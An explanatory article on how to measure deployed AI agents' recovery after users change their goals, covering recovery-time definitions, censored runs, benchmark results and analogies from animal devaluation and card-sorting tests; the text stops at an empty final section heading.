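# Measuring how quickly deployed agents recover after user goals change

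## What it means for an agent to recover after a goal changes

An AI agent recovers after a goal change when it performs well again for a user who has started to want something different. For example, a traveller who asked for a daytime flight might decide that an overnight one is fine, or someone who has drunk Coke for years might switch to Sprite. An agent that served the old goal well may keep pursuing it for a while. Tests of recovery, most of them from 2025 and 2026, measure how long that lasts, how many errors the agent makes as a result, and whether it still follows the preferences that haven't changed.

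### Agents, context and memory

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search the web or send a message. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. For instance, an agent filing receipts from a business trip reads each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

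An agent draws on its context, which includes the conversation so far, its own earlier actions and the results its tools returned. The context usually still contains what the user said at the start, including instructions the user has since withdrawn. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) classes context as short-term memory, which a system typically discards when the task ends. Long-term memory persists across sessions and holds information such as past interactions and the user's preferences. Software retrieves relevant notes from it and places them in the context of a later conversation.

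Both kinds of memory can preserve an old goal, but long-term memory can do so for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually build and test agents in episodes that reset at the end, so the past stops mattering. Once memory persists, a stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because retrieval ranks it higher. ChatGPT first got a memory in April 2024, according to OpenAI. When the company introduced a new system in June 2026, it said the old one "often became stale" and could contain contradictory entries, in a statement quoted by the news site Thurrott. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the company's internal results. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3%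 to 71.3%, which means more than a quarter of the preference checks still failed.

### What counts as a goal change

A goal change is a point after which a different action or result is right for the user because the user wants something different. The change may apply to only one task. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and, after looking at the options, rules out overnight flights. The user then allows overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more, and later asks for nonstop flights only. These preferences need not apply after the flight is booked.

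A change in a lasting preference alters the right answer in every later task that the preference affects. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with agents that keep written notes on each user. Its users are user simulators, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user in a benchmark. One simulated user likes black coffee best but prefers herbal tea when drowsy. This preference depends on context, so getting drowsy changes which drink the user wants but not the preference itself.

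A lasting change in preference and a temporary exception can look identical to an agent. Suppose the agent brings coffee and the user says that tea would have been better. The agent should replace its old note if the user no longer likes coffee, but keep the note and add an exception if the user is just tired. A wrong guess either way leads to more errors later, and a single correction may not give the agent enough information to decide. A test that never varies the context therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has learned a new preference from one that has treated temporary tiredness as a lasting change.

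The world can also change while the goal stays the same. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes these changes from changes to the goal. Of its 12 families of mid-task change, seven alter the software, its dependencies or other parts of the workspace, and two involve stale or misattributed evidence. Only three alter what the agent has to do, through newly disclosed requirements, corrective feedback or a revised goal.

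Recovering from a mistake differs from recovering after a goal change because the goal stays the same. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents with the files and command history of failed attempts, which came from a weaker model in Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). *SecondChance* (2026) uses errors from agents' own attempts and finds that the best model completes 16% of recoveries unaided. Recovery after a handover is also a separate subject. *ContinuityBench* tests it by interrupting a task and resuming it with varying notes on the earlier work, which cut average success with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from 41.7% to 28.0%.

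It is hard to say how often users change their goals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 5% were to change requirements mid-task. Together, these rates imply that users interrupted to change requirements in less than one turn in 200, but this excludes users who waited for the agent to finish before asking for something else. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,596 sessions of a deployed agent over ten weeks and found some misalignment with the user's intent in 23.7% of them, under a strict rule that two judges must agree. That figure is too broad to measure goal changes because it also includes requests that were vague or mistaken from the start. *Overseeing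 Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a smaller study of people supervising an agent, observed that participants changed their minds partway through a run and that the agent struggled to backtrack.

### Kinds of change

A goal change is announced when the user states the new goal, and silent when the agent has to infer it from feedback or events. Benchmarks have mostly used announced changes, which are easier to stage and to place in time. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) often uses them. Zhang and colleagues made the changes silent in Drift-Bench++, the benchmark from *Beyond Oracle Communication*. Their simulated user may reconsider because the agent's question raised the topic, but does not then volunteer all of the new intent.

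Whether the user announces a goal change affects what a test can fairly demand. A perfect agent can avoid every error after a clear announcement, but after a silent change it may have no reason to doubt its notes until something goes wrong. An agent in this position, which Liang and colleagues call "confidently wrong", does not ask for clarification because it sees no ambiguity.

Changes can also be abrupt or gradual. A tester can count tasks from the date of an abrupt change, but if someone eats a little less meat each month, any starting point for the count is partly arbitrary. Researchers usually handle this by assuming that preferences are piecewise stationary, which means fixed between changes. Liang and colleagues allow at most *K* changes over *T* rounds of interaction. They show that if instructions are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that never uses feedback after acting makes a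 number of errors that grows in proportion to *T*, whereas an agent that corrects its memory at the first error after each change makes at most *K* errors, provided that the feedback reveals the right action. One error per silent change is thus a reasonable ideal under these assumptions, though people's tastes may not change in steps.

Finally, a change may be full or partial. A partial change alters some of the user's preferences while the others stay valid, and it is probably the common case. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) builds its simulated users on that assumption: they still want a chair, only with new features. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, give the idea an exact form. They treat what the user wants as a set of separate goals, $G$, which the user can edit in three ways:

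- adding a goal $g$ gives $G \cup \{g\}$;
- deleting it gives $G \setminus \{g\}$;
- replacing it with $g'$ gives $(G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$.

Every goal that the edit does not mention still applies, so an agent can fail either by pursuing a goal the user removed or by dropping one the user left unchanged. The flight example also includes what DynaRev (Zhang et al.) calls a conditional override. Overnight flights are allowed only if the price gap exceeds $150, so the agent has to check fares before it knows which goal is active.

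### The recovery curve

Suppose a tester runs an agent through many tasks, changes the goal at a known point and plots the share of tasks the agent gets right. The share is steady before the change, drops when the agent continues with the old goal, rises as the agent adjusts to the new one, and then levels off, possibly lower than before the change.

Some agents barely recover after a goal changes. Liang and colleagues, using GPT-4o, gave simulated users new preferences in the third phase of a four-phase protocol and tracked success across rounds. Agents that received corrections after acting improved steeply. An agent that could only ask questions before acting hardly improved, because it relied on old notes written with confidence and so didn't ask. On household tasks, it did worse than an agent with no memory.

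Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured the climb in success after a goal changes mid-task. They interrupted six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3, during website tasks and counted how many runs reached the updated goal within a given number of further actions. Success rose quickly for about ten actions and then levelled off. When the user had added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 reached roughly 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty. Mistral Large 3 ended near 23%. The curve counts cumulative successes and cannot fall, so it shows the climb and the final level but not the drop in performance after the change.

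The recovery curve gives two quantities. Recovery time is the number of turns, actions or tasks between the goal change and the agent's return to a stated level of performance. Transition error is the number of errors in that interval, or the total damage they cause. An agent that fails five tasks in a row may take as long to recover as one that fails only one of five, but it has a much larger transition error. Some of these errors are stale errors, which come from acting on the goal the user has dropped, and others would have happened even if the goal had not changed.

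Retention is the share of unchanged preferences that an agent still respects after the user changes another one. If an agent knows ten preferences, the user revises one, and the agent then respects eight of the other nine, retention is 8/9, or about 89%. Testers need to measure retention separately from recovery time, because an agent that wiped its whole memory at every change might still have an excellent recovery time on the changed preference.

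### Two agents with the same score

In a hypothetical run of 20 tasks, the goal changes after task 10. Agent A completes the first ten tasks, fails the next six and completes the last four. Agent B completes seven of the first ten and seven of the second ten, with its failures scattered.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tasks 11–20 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
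| All 20 tasks | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Tasks failed before recovery | 6 | no drop |

Both score 70%. Agent A's only failures are on the six tasks right after the goal changes. Agent B was already failing some tasks before the change, and the change did not make it worse. Developers would need to make A update faster and make B better at the tasks themselves. A user who knew about A's problem could watch it closely after each change of plan, but that precaution wouldn't help with B.

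Which agent is preferable depends on how often goals change. If A fails six tasks in total after each change and B keeps failing three in ten, then B fails 0.3*n* of the *n* tasks between changes, which equals A's six failures at *n* = 20. A is therefore preferable when changes are more than 20 tasks apart, and B when they are closer together.

Twenty tasks are too few to settle much about a real agent, and tasks 11 to 16 may just have been hard. A no-change control, a matched run of the same length with an unchanged goal, would show whether A fails them anyway. But the underlying problem also occurs in real comparisons. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) ranked methods of managing an agent's memory separately by long-run accuracy and by recovery after a shift. For simple word-matching methods on LoCoMo, a test built on long conversations, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.30, where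 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. On a second dataset it was 0.02. These shifts were in the data and need not involve changes in what a user wants, so the result applies only indirectly to agents A and B.

Standard benchmarks would not reveal A's weakness because they hold the goal fixed. As recently as October 2026, DynaRev (Zhang et al.) reported that most tests of web agents specify the user's goal in full before the run and do not change it. A benchmark made of tasks like the first ten would give A 100% and B 70%. Adding more tasks would not expose the weakness, even if each had a different goal, because the agent starts each one afresh, with no superseded instruction in its context and no outdated note in its memory.

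Repeating the runs does not help much either. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which criticizes single success scores on similar grounds, rates 15 agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, but not on adaptation to a new goal. Even when the goal does change, a final pass-or-fail result can hide how quickly an agent recovered. Rana and colleagues observe that it gives an agent that meanders for ten turns the same credit as one that adapts at once.

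## How recovery time is defined

To measure recovery time, a tester has to decide when to start the clock, what to count, what level of performance the agent must reach and how long it must stay there. Different choices can give very different numbers for the same run. Sometimes the agent never recovers from a change, so there is no recovery time to record, and how the tester handles these cases can determine which of two agents looks faster.

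### When the clock starts

Suppose a user stops wanting coffee after task 100. At task 104, the user mentions that coffee has been ruining their sleep. At task 108, the agent has to order a drink for the first time since the change, and it orders coffee. The user corrects it, but it orders coffee again at task 112. After a second correction, it orders tea from task 115 onwards. Recovery took 15 tasks counted from the change, 11 from the first evidence of it, and 7 from the first error.

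Counting recovery time from the change itself includes tasks in which the agent had no way of knowing about the change, so the result depends partly on when the test reveals it. Counting from the first evidence is fairer to the agent, but someone has to judge whether a remark about sleep was enough to infer the change. The first error is easier to identify, but starting there leaves out every change that the agent handles without an error. If another agent inferred the change from the remark and ordered tea at task 108, its average would exclude that success and cover only the changes it handled badly.

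When the user announces a change, the agent gets the first evidence of it as it happens. Testers can come close to this with unannounced changes by making each one immediately before the first task it affects. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* with ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. They made 26 unannounced changes, such as moving a resource or altering a rule. They measure recovery time from the first affected task, when the agent's tools can already reveal the change. These are changes in the world rather than in what the user wants, but the same schedule would work for an unannounced goal change.

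A tester can also record several starting points and report the intervals between them. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, did this for 1,403 errors that agents made on computer and web tasks. In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8, so it took two steps to notice the error and three more to correct it. Across the dataset, agents mostly noticed errors within about one step, while the time from noticing to correcting varied much more. These were the agents' own errors, not changes of goal, but the same split could separate an agent that is slow to notice a new goal from one that notices and is slow to act on it. The split isn't always possible, because 172 of the 725 recoveries had no visible moment of recognition.

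### What the clock counts

In the coffee example, the seven tasks after the first error contained only two corrections. Unlike the number of corrections, the number of tasks depends on how often drinks come up. Liang and colleagues' ideal of one error per silent change is also a count of corrections. Within a single task, the natural unit is turns or actions, as in the Goal-Shift Recovery Time of Rana and colleagues. Turns are closer to the user's effort and actions to the agent's, so an agent that takes thirty actions between two messages can look quick when recovery is measured in turns but slow when it is measured in actions.

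Earlier work on data streams shows that recovery time can depend heavily on the unit used to count it. This field studies models that keep learning as data arrive, such as spam filters, and calls a change in the data "concept drift". In *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021) trained a model on successive chunks of data and varied the chunk size. After an abrupt change, accuracy returned after roughly the same number of chunks whatever their size. All the versions therefore recovered about equally fast when counted in updates, but a version with chunks of 10,000 examples would need about twenty times as many examples as one with chunks of 500. Similarly, an agent that rewrites its notes once a day might need no more rewrites to recover than one that rewrites them after every task, yet fail many more tasks in the meantime.

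### Which level counts as recovered

Two formulas from data-stream research set the level by the model's own record. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, defined drift restoration time as

$$\mathrm{DRT} = t_{\mathrm{res}} - t_d, \qquad t_{\mathrm{res}} = \min\Big\{\,t \ge t_d : L_t \le \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} L_{t_d-w}\Big\}.$$

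Here $t_d$ is the step at which the change happens, $L_t$ is the model's loss at step $t$, and $W$ is the number of steps before the change used to compute the average loss. The model has recovered at the first step where its loss is no higher than that average. The formula requires a known change point, which is rarely available in real data but is available in a benchmark where the tester introduces the changes.

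Kozal and colleagues had proposed sample restoration a year earlier, with a threshold taken from the period after the change. The tester finds the chunk $t_{\min}$ with the lowest accuracy, then the highest accuracy from there until the end of the phase, and multiplies this maximum by a chosen share $p$:

$$r = p \cdot \max_{t \ge t_{\min}} \mathrm{acc}_t, \qquad \mathrm{SR}(p) = \sum_{t=0}^{t_r} c_t.$$

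The model has recovered at $t_r$, the first chunk from $t_{\min}$ onwards whose accuracy is at least the threshold $r$. $\mathrm{SR}(p)$ is the sum of the chunk sizes $c_t$ up to that point, or the number of examples the model needed to recover. Kozal and colleagues set $p$ to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The threshold can be calculated only after the phase ends, and a longer phase may raise it by giving the model time to reach a higher maximum accuracy.

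Both formulas flatter a weak agent. In the hypothetical example below, each agent works through blocks of ten tasks after a goal change.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success before the change | 90% | 50% |
| Success in the next five blocks | 50, 70, 80, 85, 90% | 40, 50, 50, 50, 50% |
| Drift restoration time | 4 blocks | 1 block |
| Sample restoration, *p* = 0.9 | 40 tasks | 20 tasks |
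| First block with at least 70% success | second | never |

The strong agent does better than the weak one in every block, yet both formulas rate it as slower to recover. The weak agent performed poorly before the goal changed, so its performance could drop only a little and it had little to regain. With a fixed threshold of 70%, the strong agent is rated as faster.

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models set prices for customers, half of whom swapped two of their preferences partway through. The benchmark compares each model's later win rate with its own peak just before the swap. Some models that had learned quickly before the swap adapted poorly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had levelled off earlier, ended above its old peak after one type of swap. One explanation in the paper is that strong beliefs are hard to revise. That may be right, but using each model's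 own peak as the threshold could by itself produce some of the same pattern, because a model with a higher peak needs a higher win rate to count as recovered.

A fixed threshold has the opposite fault. If the new goal is harder than the old one, even an agent that adjusts perfectly may stay below 70%. A better reference is a clean run, a matched run in which the agent has the final goal from the start. An earlier measure, Shaker and Hüllermeier's restoration time, makes a similar comparison, as Kozal and colleagues describe it. It compares a mixed stream with one stream containing only the old pattern and another containing only the new one. Timing starts when performance on the mixed stream falls below 95% of the level on the old stream, and stops when it rises above 95% of the level on the new stream. A weak agent can still recover quickly relative to its clean run, because that run is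 weak too, so testers have to report the performance level alongside the recovery time.

Some definitions of recovery are based on a system's internal state rather than its performance. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning algorithm as recovered once its model is based only on data from after the change. Similarly, an agent would have recovered once its memory contained no outdated notes. This definition is easy to check but can be too strict. Tahmasbi and colleagues found that some models fitted both the old and the new data, and that training these models further was more efficient than starting again. An agent could likewise keep the note "liked coffee until May" and still correctly order tea every time.

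Huang and colleagues also score the agent's saved notes, using a language model to compare them with a list of currently true facts after each task. To count as recovered, the agent must have notes that contain every fact the change introduced and every still-valid fact it had recorded correctly before the change. Correct notes do not guarantee correct actions, however. GPT-5.4 steadily improved its notes on how the applications were organized but still averaged only 15% on the tasks.

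### How long the level must hold

Drift restoration time ends at the first step that meets the threshold, even if the next step falls below it. This rule is tolerable when each step averages many examples. It works badly when each step is one task that the agent passes or fails, because a single pass always meets the threshold. An agent that passes 20% of tasks by luck would be counted as recovered after four failures on average, without learning anything about the new goal.

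One remedy is to require several successes in a row. If an agent succeeds with probability $q$ on each task, independently of the others, it needs $(q^{-m}-1)/(1-q)$ tasks on average to produce a run of $m$ successes. For a run of three, that is 155 tasks at 20% success and 3.7 at 90%. The rule separates the two agents clearly but delays the recorded date of recovery, so a tester should date recovery to the start of the run and use the rest only as confirmation. Huang and colleagues do not require persistence. Their measure records the first task after which the notes are complete, even if errors appear in the notes later.

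The strictest definition comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*. They study models that go on adjusting themselves after deployment, using new data without correct answers attached. Their (ε, δ)-recovery complexity is

$$\tau(\epsilon,\delta) = \inf\Big\{\,t : \sup_{u \ge t} \Pr(\mathcal{E}_u > \epsilon) \le \delta\Big\}.$$

The excess risk $\mathcal{E}_u$ is the model's expected loss at time $u$ minus that of a reference model. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, recovery is the first moment from which the model's chance of being more than 0.05 worse than the reference stays at or below 10% at every later step. One lucky success is not enough, because the condition covers all later steps, and one unlucky failure does not cancel a recovery, because the condition only limits the probability of failure. The condition applies to each step separately,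 so a recovered model may still exceed the 0.05 limit on about five of the next fifty steps.

A tester can only approximate recovery time defined this way, because estimating a probability at each step takes many repeated runs and a finite test can't show what happens after it ends. Zhou and colleagues use as their reference the best model the method could reach near its starting point, judged by the stand-in objective it trains on. If that model is poor, a method can recover to its level and still perform badly, so the measure can still make the method look better than it is.

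Zhou and colleagues also prove a minimum recovery time for their setting. The model is given no correct answers, so it optimizes a stand-in objective, such as the confidence of its own predictions. Let $\alpha$ measure how well this objective points towards lower real error, $B$ be the number of examples per step, and $\epsilon$ be the tolerated error. If the stand-in has no systematic bias, recovery takes at least on the order of $1/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$ steps, and a simple method matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly doubles the recovery time, and halving $\alpha$ roughly quadruples it. If the bias is too large for the accuracy required, recovery is not guaranteed, however many steps the model takes. In their experiments, Tent, a standard method, improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of image corruption in three datasets, but collapsed when successive images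 were strongly correlated and the stand-in began to point away from lower error.

The proofs assume small numerical updates to a model's parameters and smooth losses, so the rates do not carry over to an agent that edits written notes. The definition does, with the clean condition as the reference. A further result links recovery time to the experience of a long deployment. If a stream of $T$ steps contains $K$ changes, the average probability of exceeding the error limit is at most

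$$\rho \le \delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T},$$

after a correction for treating gradual drift as a series of jumps. With nine changes in 1,000 steps, a recovery time of 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 25%. The same agent with only one change in that time would have a bound of 9%.

### Changes from which the agent never recovers

Suppose two agents each face ten goal changes, and the tester stops each run ten turns after the change. Agent X recovers from seven changes, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 turns, and never from the other three. Agent Y recovers from all ten, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 and 6 turns. If the tester averages only the recoveries, X takes 2.3 turns and Y takes 3.4, so X looks faster. If each failure counts as ten turns, X's average rises to 4.6, and Y looks faster.

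The first average favors X because it leaves out the three hard changes that X failed to recover from. The two agents have identical times on their seven quickest changes, and Y's average is higher only because Y also recovered from those three. If X started recovering from them too, after six turns each, its average would get worse.

Duan and colleagues' results provide a real example, again with agents' own errors in place of goal changes. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. The median recovery on these tasks took two steps for every model, but that median covers only recovered errors. If unrecovered errors count as slower than all the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no median recovery time, since it recovered from fewer than half. A reader who saw only the speeds would think the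 models were equally good at recovering, but Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting frequency and speed separately.

Statisticians call a case censored when observation ends before the event happens. If a tester stops after ten turns and X has not yet recovered from three of the changes, the tester knows only that those recovery times are longer than ten turns, not whether X would ever have recovered. Short tests leave many recovery times censored. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way users like to interact, each user's timeline covers 99 sessions over four months, but each preference that changes comes up in only two ordinary sessions afterwards. An agent that needs three such sessions to adjust therefore looks the same as one that never would.

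A cumulative recovery curve handles this without deleting anything. For each turn $k$, it shows the share $F(k)$ of all changes from which the agent has recovered by then:

| Turns since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent Y | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The curves for X and Y coincide for five turns, and then Y's rises to 100% while X's stays at 70%. The median recovery time would not show this difference, because it is three turns for both agents. Zou and colleagues use the same kind of curve for success, but with actions instead of turns.

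The restricted mean turns the curve into one number. It is the average recovery time with every case capped at a limit $H$:

$$\mathrm{RM}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i, H) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big(1 - F(k)\big).$$

$T_i$ is the recovery time after change $i$, and $n$ is the number of changes. The second expression is the area above the curve up to the limit. At $H = 10$ it gives the earlier figures of 4.6 and 3.4 turns. A failure adds more to an agent's figure when the limit is higher. With a limit of six turns, both agents score 3.4, but with a limit of twenty, X's figure rises to 7.6 while Y's stays the same. A tester should therefore fix the limit in advance, preferably at a point where a user would have given up, and publish the curve as well.

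The calculation is simple only if the tester follows every change for the full ten turns. Runs often end early, because the conversation stops or the goal changes again. Dropping those runs discards information, and counting them as failures understates recovery. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which at each turn uses only the runs still under observation. Suppose an agent recovers from two of ten changes on the first turn, one run then ends early, and the agent recovers from one of the remaining seven changes on the second turn. The estimated share still unrecovered is 8/10 × 6/7, or about 69%. This assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to recovery, so the estimate will be too favourable if users leave when an agent keeps getting things wrong.

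Huang and colleagues define recovery timeliness as $100(L-\tau+1)/L$, where $L$ is the number of tasks before the next change or the end of the stream, and $\tau$ is the task after which the agent's notes are first complete. An agent that never recovers gets zero, which avoids the error that favoured X. However, the score depends on $L$ as well as the delay. Recovery at the second task earns 75 when $L$ is 4 and 94 when $L$ is 16, so a score of 75 cannot be converted into a number of tasks without knowing $L$.

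Their results from 20 models, published in November 2026, show why one summary measure is not enough. No model recorded more than 38% of the required updates after the first affected task, yet the highest timeliness score was 79. GPT-6 Astra ranked second for timeliness and tenth for immediate updating, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked ninth for timeliness and second for immediate updating. In 487 cases where a model's notes had been right before the change, the notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. An average over completed recoveries alone would have left out most of the facts that were still missing.

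### Ranking by accuracy and by recovery

In Zhang's ShiftBench, a poster at an ICLR (2026) workshop on agent memory, ranking methods by long-run accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by recovery, which suggests that developers need to measure recovery separately. ShiftBench, presented at the machine-learning conference in April, marks the stretches of data that contain a shift in two existing tests of conversational memory and scores recovery with Recovery@T. As the name suggests, this measures recovery by a set horizon $T$. Such a measure corresponds to one point on the cumulative curve, so the result depends on $T$. Agents X and Y would tie at any horizon up to five turns, and Y would score higher from six turns on.

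The first dataset, LoCoMo, has ten long dialogues with 1,986 questions, according to *Harness the Memory* (2026). The second, HaluMem-Long, is a long version of HaluMem, which separately tests whether a system extracts, updates and uses memories correctly, as *DeltaMem* (2026) describes. *Route to Remember* (2026) notes that HaluMem has questions after every session, some of them about updated or conflicting facts. This makes it better suited in one respect to studying recovery, because questions asked only at the end of a dialogue can show whether a system has recovered but not when.

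Zhang reports Spearman correlations between the accuracy and recovery rankings of −0.30 on LoCoMo and 0.02 on HaluMem-Long. On LoCoMo, after an interruption, 60% of method pairs were in opposite order in the two rankings, as were half on HaluMem-Long. A developer who chose among these methods by accuracy would have learned almost nothing about which recovered best, and on LoCoMo would have tended to choose one that recovered slowly.

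The evidence for the LoCoMo reversal is weak, however. The word-matching methods were all variants of TF–IDF, a decades-old technique that gives rare words more weight, and none used a language model to decide what to store or revise. There also seem to have been few of them. A correlation of −0.30 with 60% of pairs reversed matches five methods with six of their ten pairs reversed, although averages over several runs could give the same figures. If there were five, about a third of random orderings would give a correlation at least as negative. Another LoCoMo comparison in ShiftBench showed a much milder effect, with the correlation falling from 0.94 to 0.70 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 0.12 to 0.37).

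The larger comparison in ReScopeBench does not show this reversal. Across the 20 models for which Huang and colleagues published scores, the correlation between average task performance and recovery timeliness is about 0.93. This is partly because a few very weak models do badly at everything. Among the twelve models that scored above 70 on the tasks, the correlation is about 0.73. Task performance also includes the tasks after each change, which makes the two rankings more similar. Task performance may therefore be a fair guide to recovery when models differ widely in ability, but a poorer one when they are closely matched. Like ShiftBench, however, ReScopeBench does not test changes in what a user wants.

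## Tests that teach preferences, change them and test again

In a phased protocol, a tester teaches the agent a user's preferences, tests what it has learned, changes the preferences, lets the agent learn again, and tests it again. The first test matters as much as the second, because recovery can't be measured in an agent that never learned the old preferences. Because testers make the change themselves, they can use the same requests in both tests, so that only the correct answers differ.

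Psychologists and machine-learning researchers used this design well before anyone tried it on agents with memories. Their experiments show that a tester can easily misread behavior after a change.

### Devaluation tests in animals

Experimenters test whether a rat presses a lever to get food or merely out of habit by making the food unattractive and then offering the lever again. They may pair the food with poison, or let the rat eat its fill beforehand. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that Adams first found that moderately trained animals pressed less once the food had lost its value, but overtrained animals did not. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) lists complex tasks as another condition that favors goal-directed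 behavior over habit.

An agent's history could have a similar effect, since more tasks under the old goal leave more notes and messages that reflect it. Testers comparing two agents should therefore give both the same amount of practice before the goal changes.

Pressing the lever produces no food during the devaluation test, because a rat that tasted the food could learn from it. The experimenter wants to know whether the rat uses what it already knows. Testers can withhold feedback from an agent for the same reason.

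A rat that has just eaten may also press less because it is full or sleepy. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* describes a test that controls for this with two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. The experimenters gave each rat free access to one of the rewards for an hour, then offered both levers for ten minutes and calculated

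$$\text{devaluation index} = \frac{V-D}{V+D},$$

where $V$ is the number of presses on the lever for the still-valued reward and $D$ the number on the other. A rat that presses 30 times for the valued reward and 10 times for the devalued one scores 0.5, and a rat that ignores the difference scores about 0. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the comparison is between two days. Each mouse took one test after filling up on the flavor it had earned in training and another after filling up on a different flavor. Both designs check how the animal behaves towards a reward that has kept its value, much as a test of retention checks the preferences that a user has kept.

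### Card sorting and perseverative errors

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, a player matches each new card to one of four reference cards. The correct match depends on color, shape or the number of symbols, but the player is told only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. A mistake made by continuing to follow the old rule is called a perseverative error. This corresponds to a stale error, with a sorting rule in place of a user's goal.

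Even a perfect player makes about one perseverative error after each rule change, because that error is the first evidence of the change. Two possible rules then remain, and the player tries the wrong one half the time, which adds half an error of another kind on average. The total is slightly lower if some cards fit two rules at once.

Studies of language models have reached opposite conclusions about how well they do this. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, which answered without reasoning first. The models were right 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice and typically 70% to 80% for people. Perseverative errors made up 31% to 50% of all answers and did not become rarer as the models saw more of the new rule. In contrast, *Large Language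 Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than 120 human participants, while DeepSeek-R1 matched them.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reports both results from the same models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each sorted 64 cards described in text, and the rule changed after ten correct choices in a row. The models completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 rules when they answered directly and 4.6 to 5.0 when they reasoned step by step, compared with 4.7 for people. The pattern held when alien planetary systems replaced the cards, so the models were probably not just relying on memory of a famous test. Step-by-step reasoning thus explains much of the disagreement, though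 the models that de Langis and colleagues tested were also weaker.

Li and colleagues also noticed that most models made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas people did the opposite. They present this as evidence of a non-human way of learning, but nearly perfect play would produce the same pattern, because one perseverative error is unavoidable each time the rule changes. In the best condition of Hao and colleagues, the rule changed five times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors, only slightly more than the unavoidable five, and 2.0 other errors.

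A low count of perseverative errors can also be misleading. When the same three models saw the cards as images and answered directly, they averaged only 1.7 to 6.2 of these errors, fewer than Claude made at its best. They had hardly ever worked out a rule, so they rarely had an old one to persist with.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, use an error rate that excludes the first error after a rule change, which is unavoidable because feedback has not yet ruled anything out. They count how often a model uses a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last change, as a share of the turns on which there was such a rule. They gave three kinds of test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did best on card sorting, and the top models reached the human range on text. Weaker models struggled with images,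 and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or returned to one that had already failed.

Card sorting is easier than recovering from most goal changes in deployment because there are only three or four possible rules, feedback follows every choice, and the whole record is in the model's context. A model that does well at card sorting may still fail in deployment if its knowledge of the user comes from notes written months ago.

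### A change the agent sees in only one place

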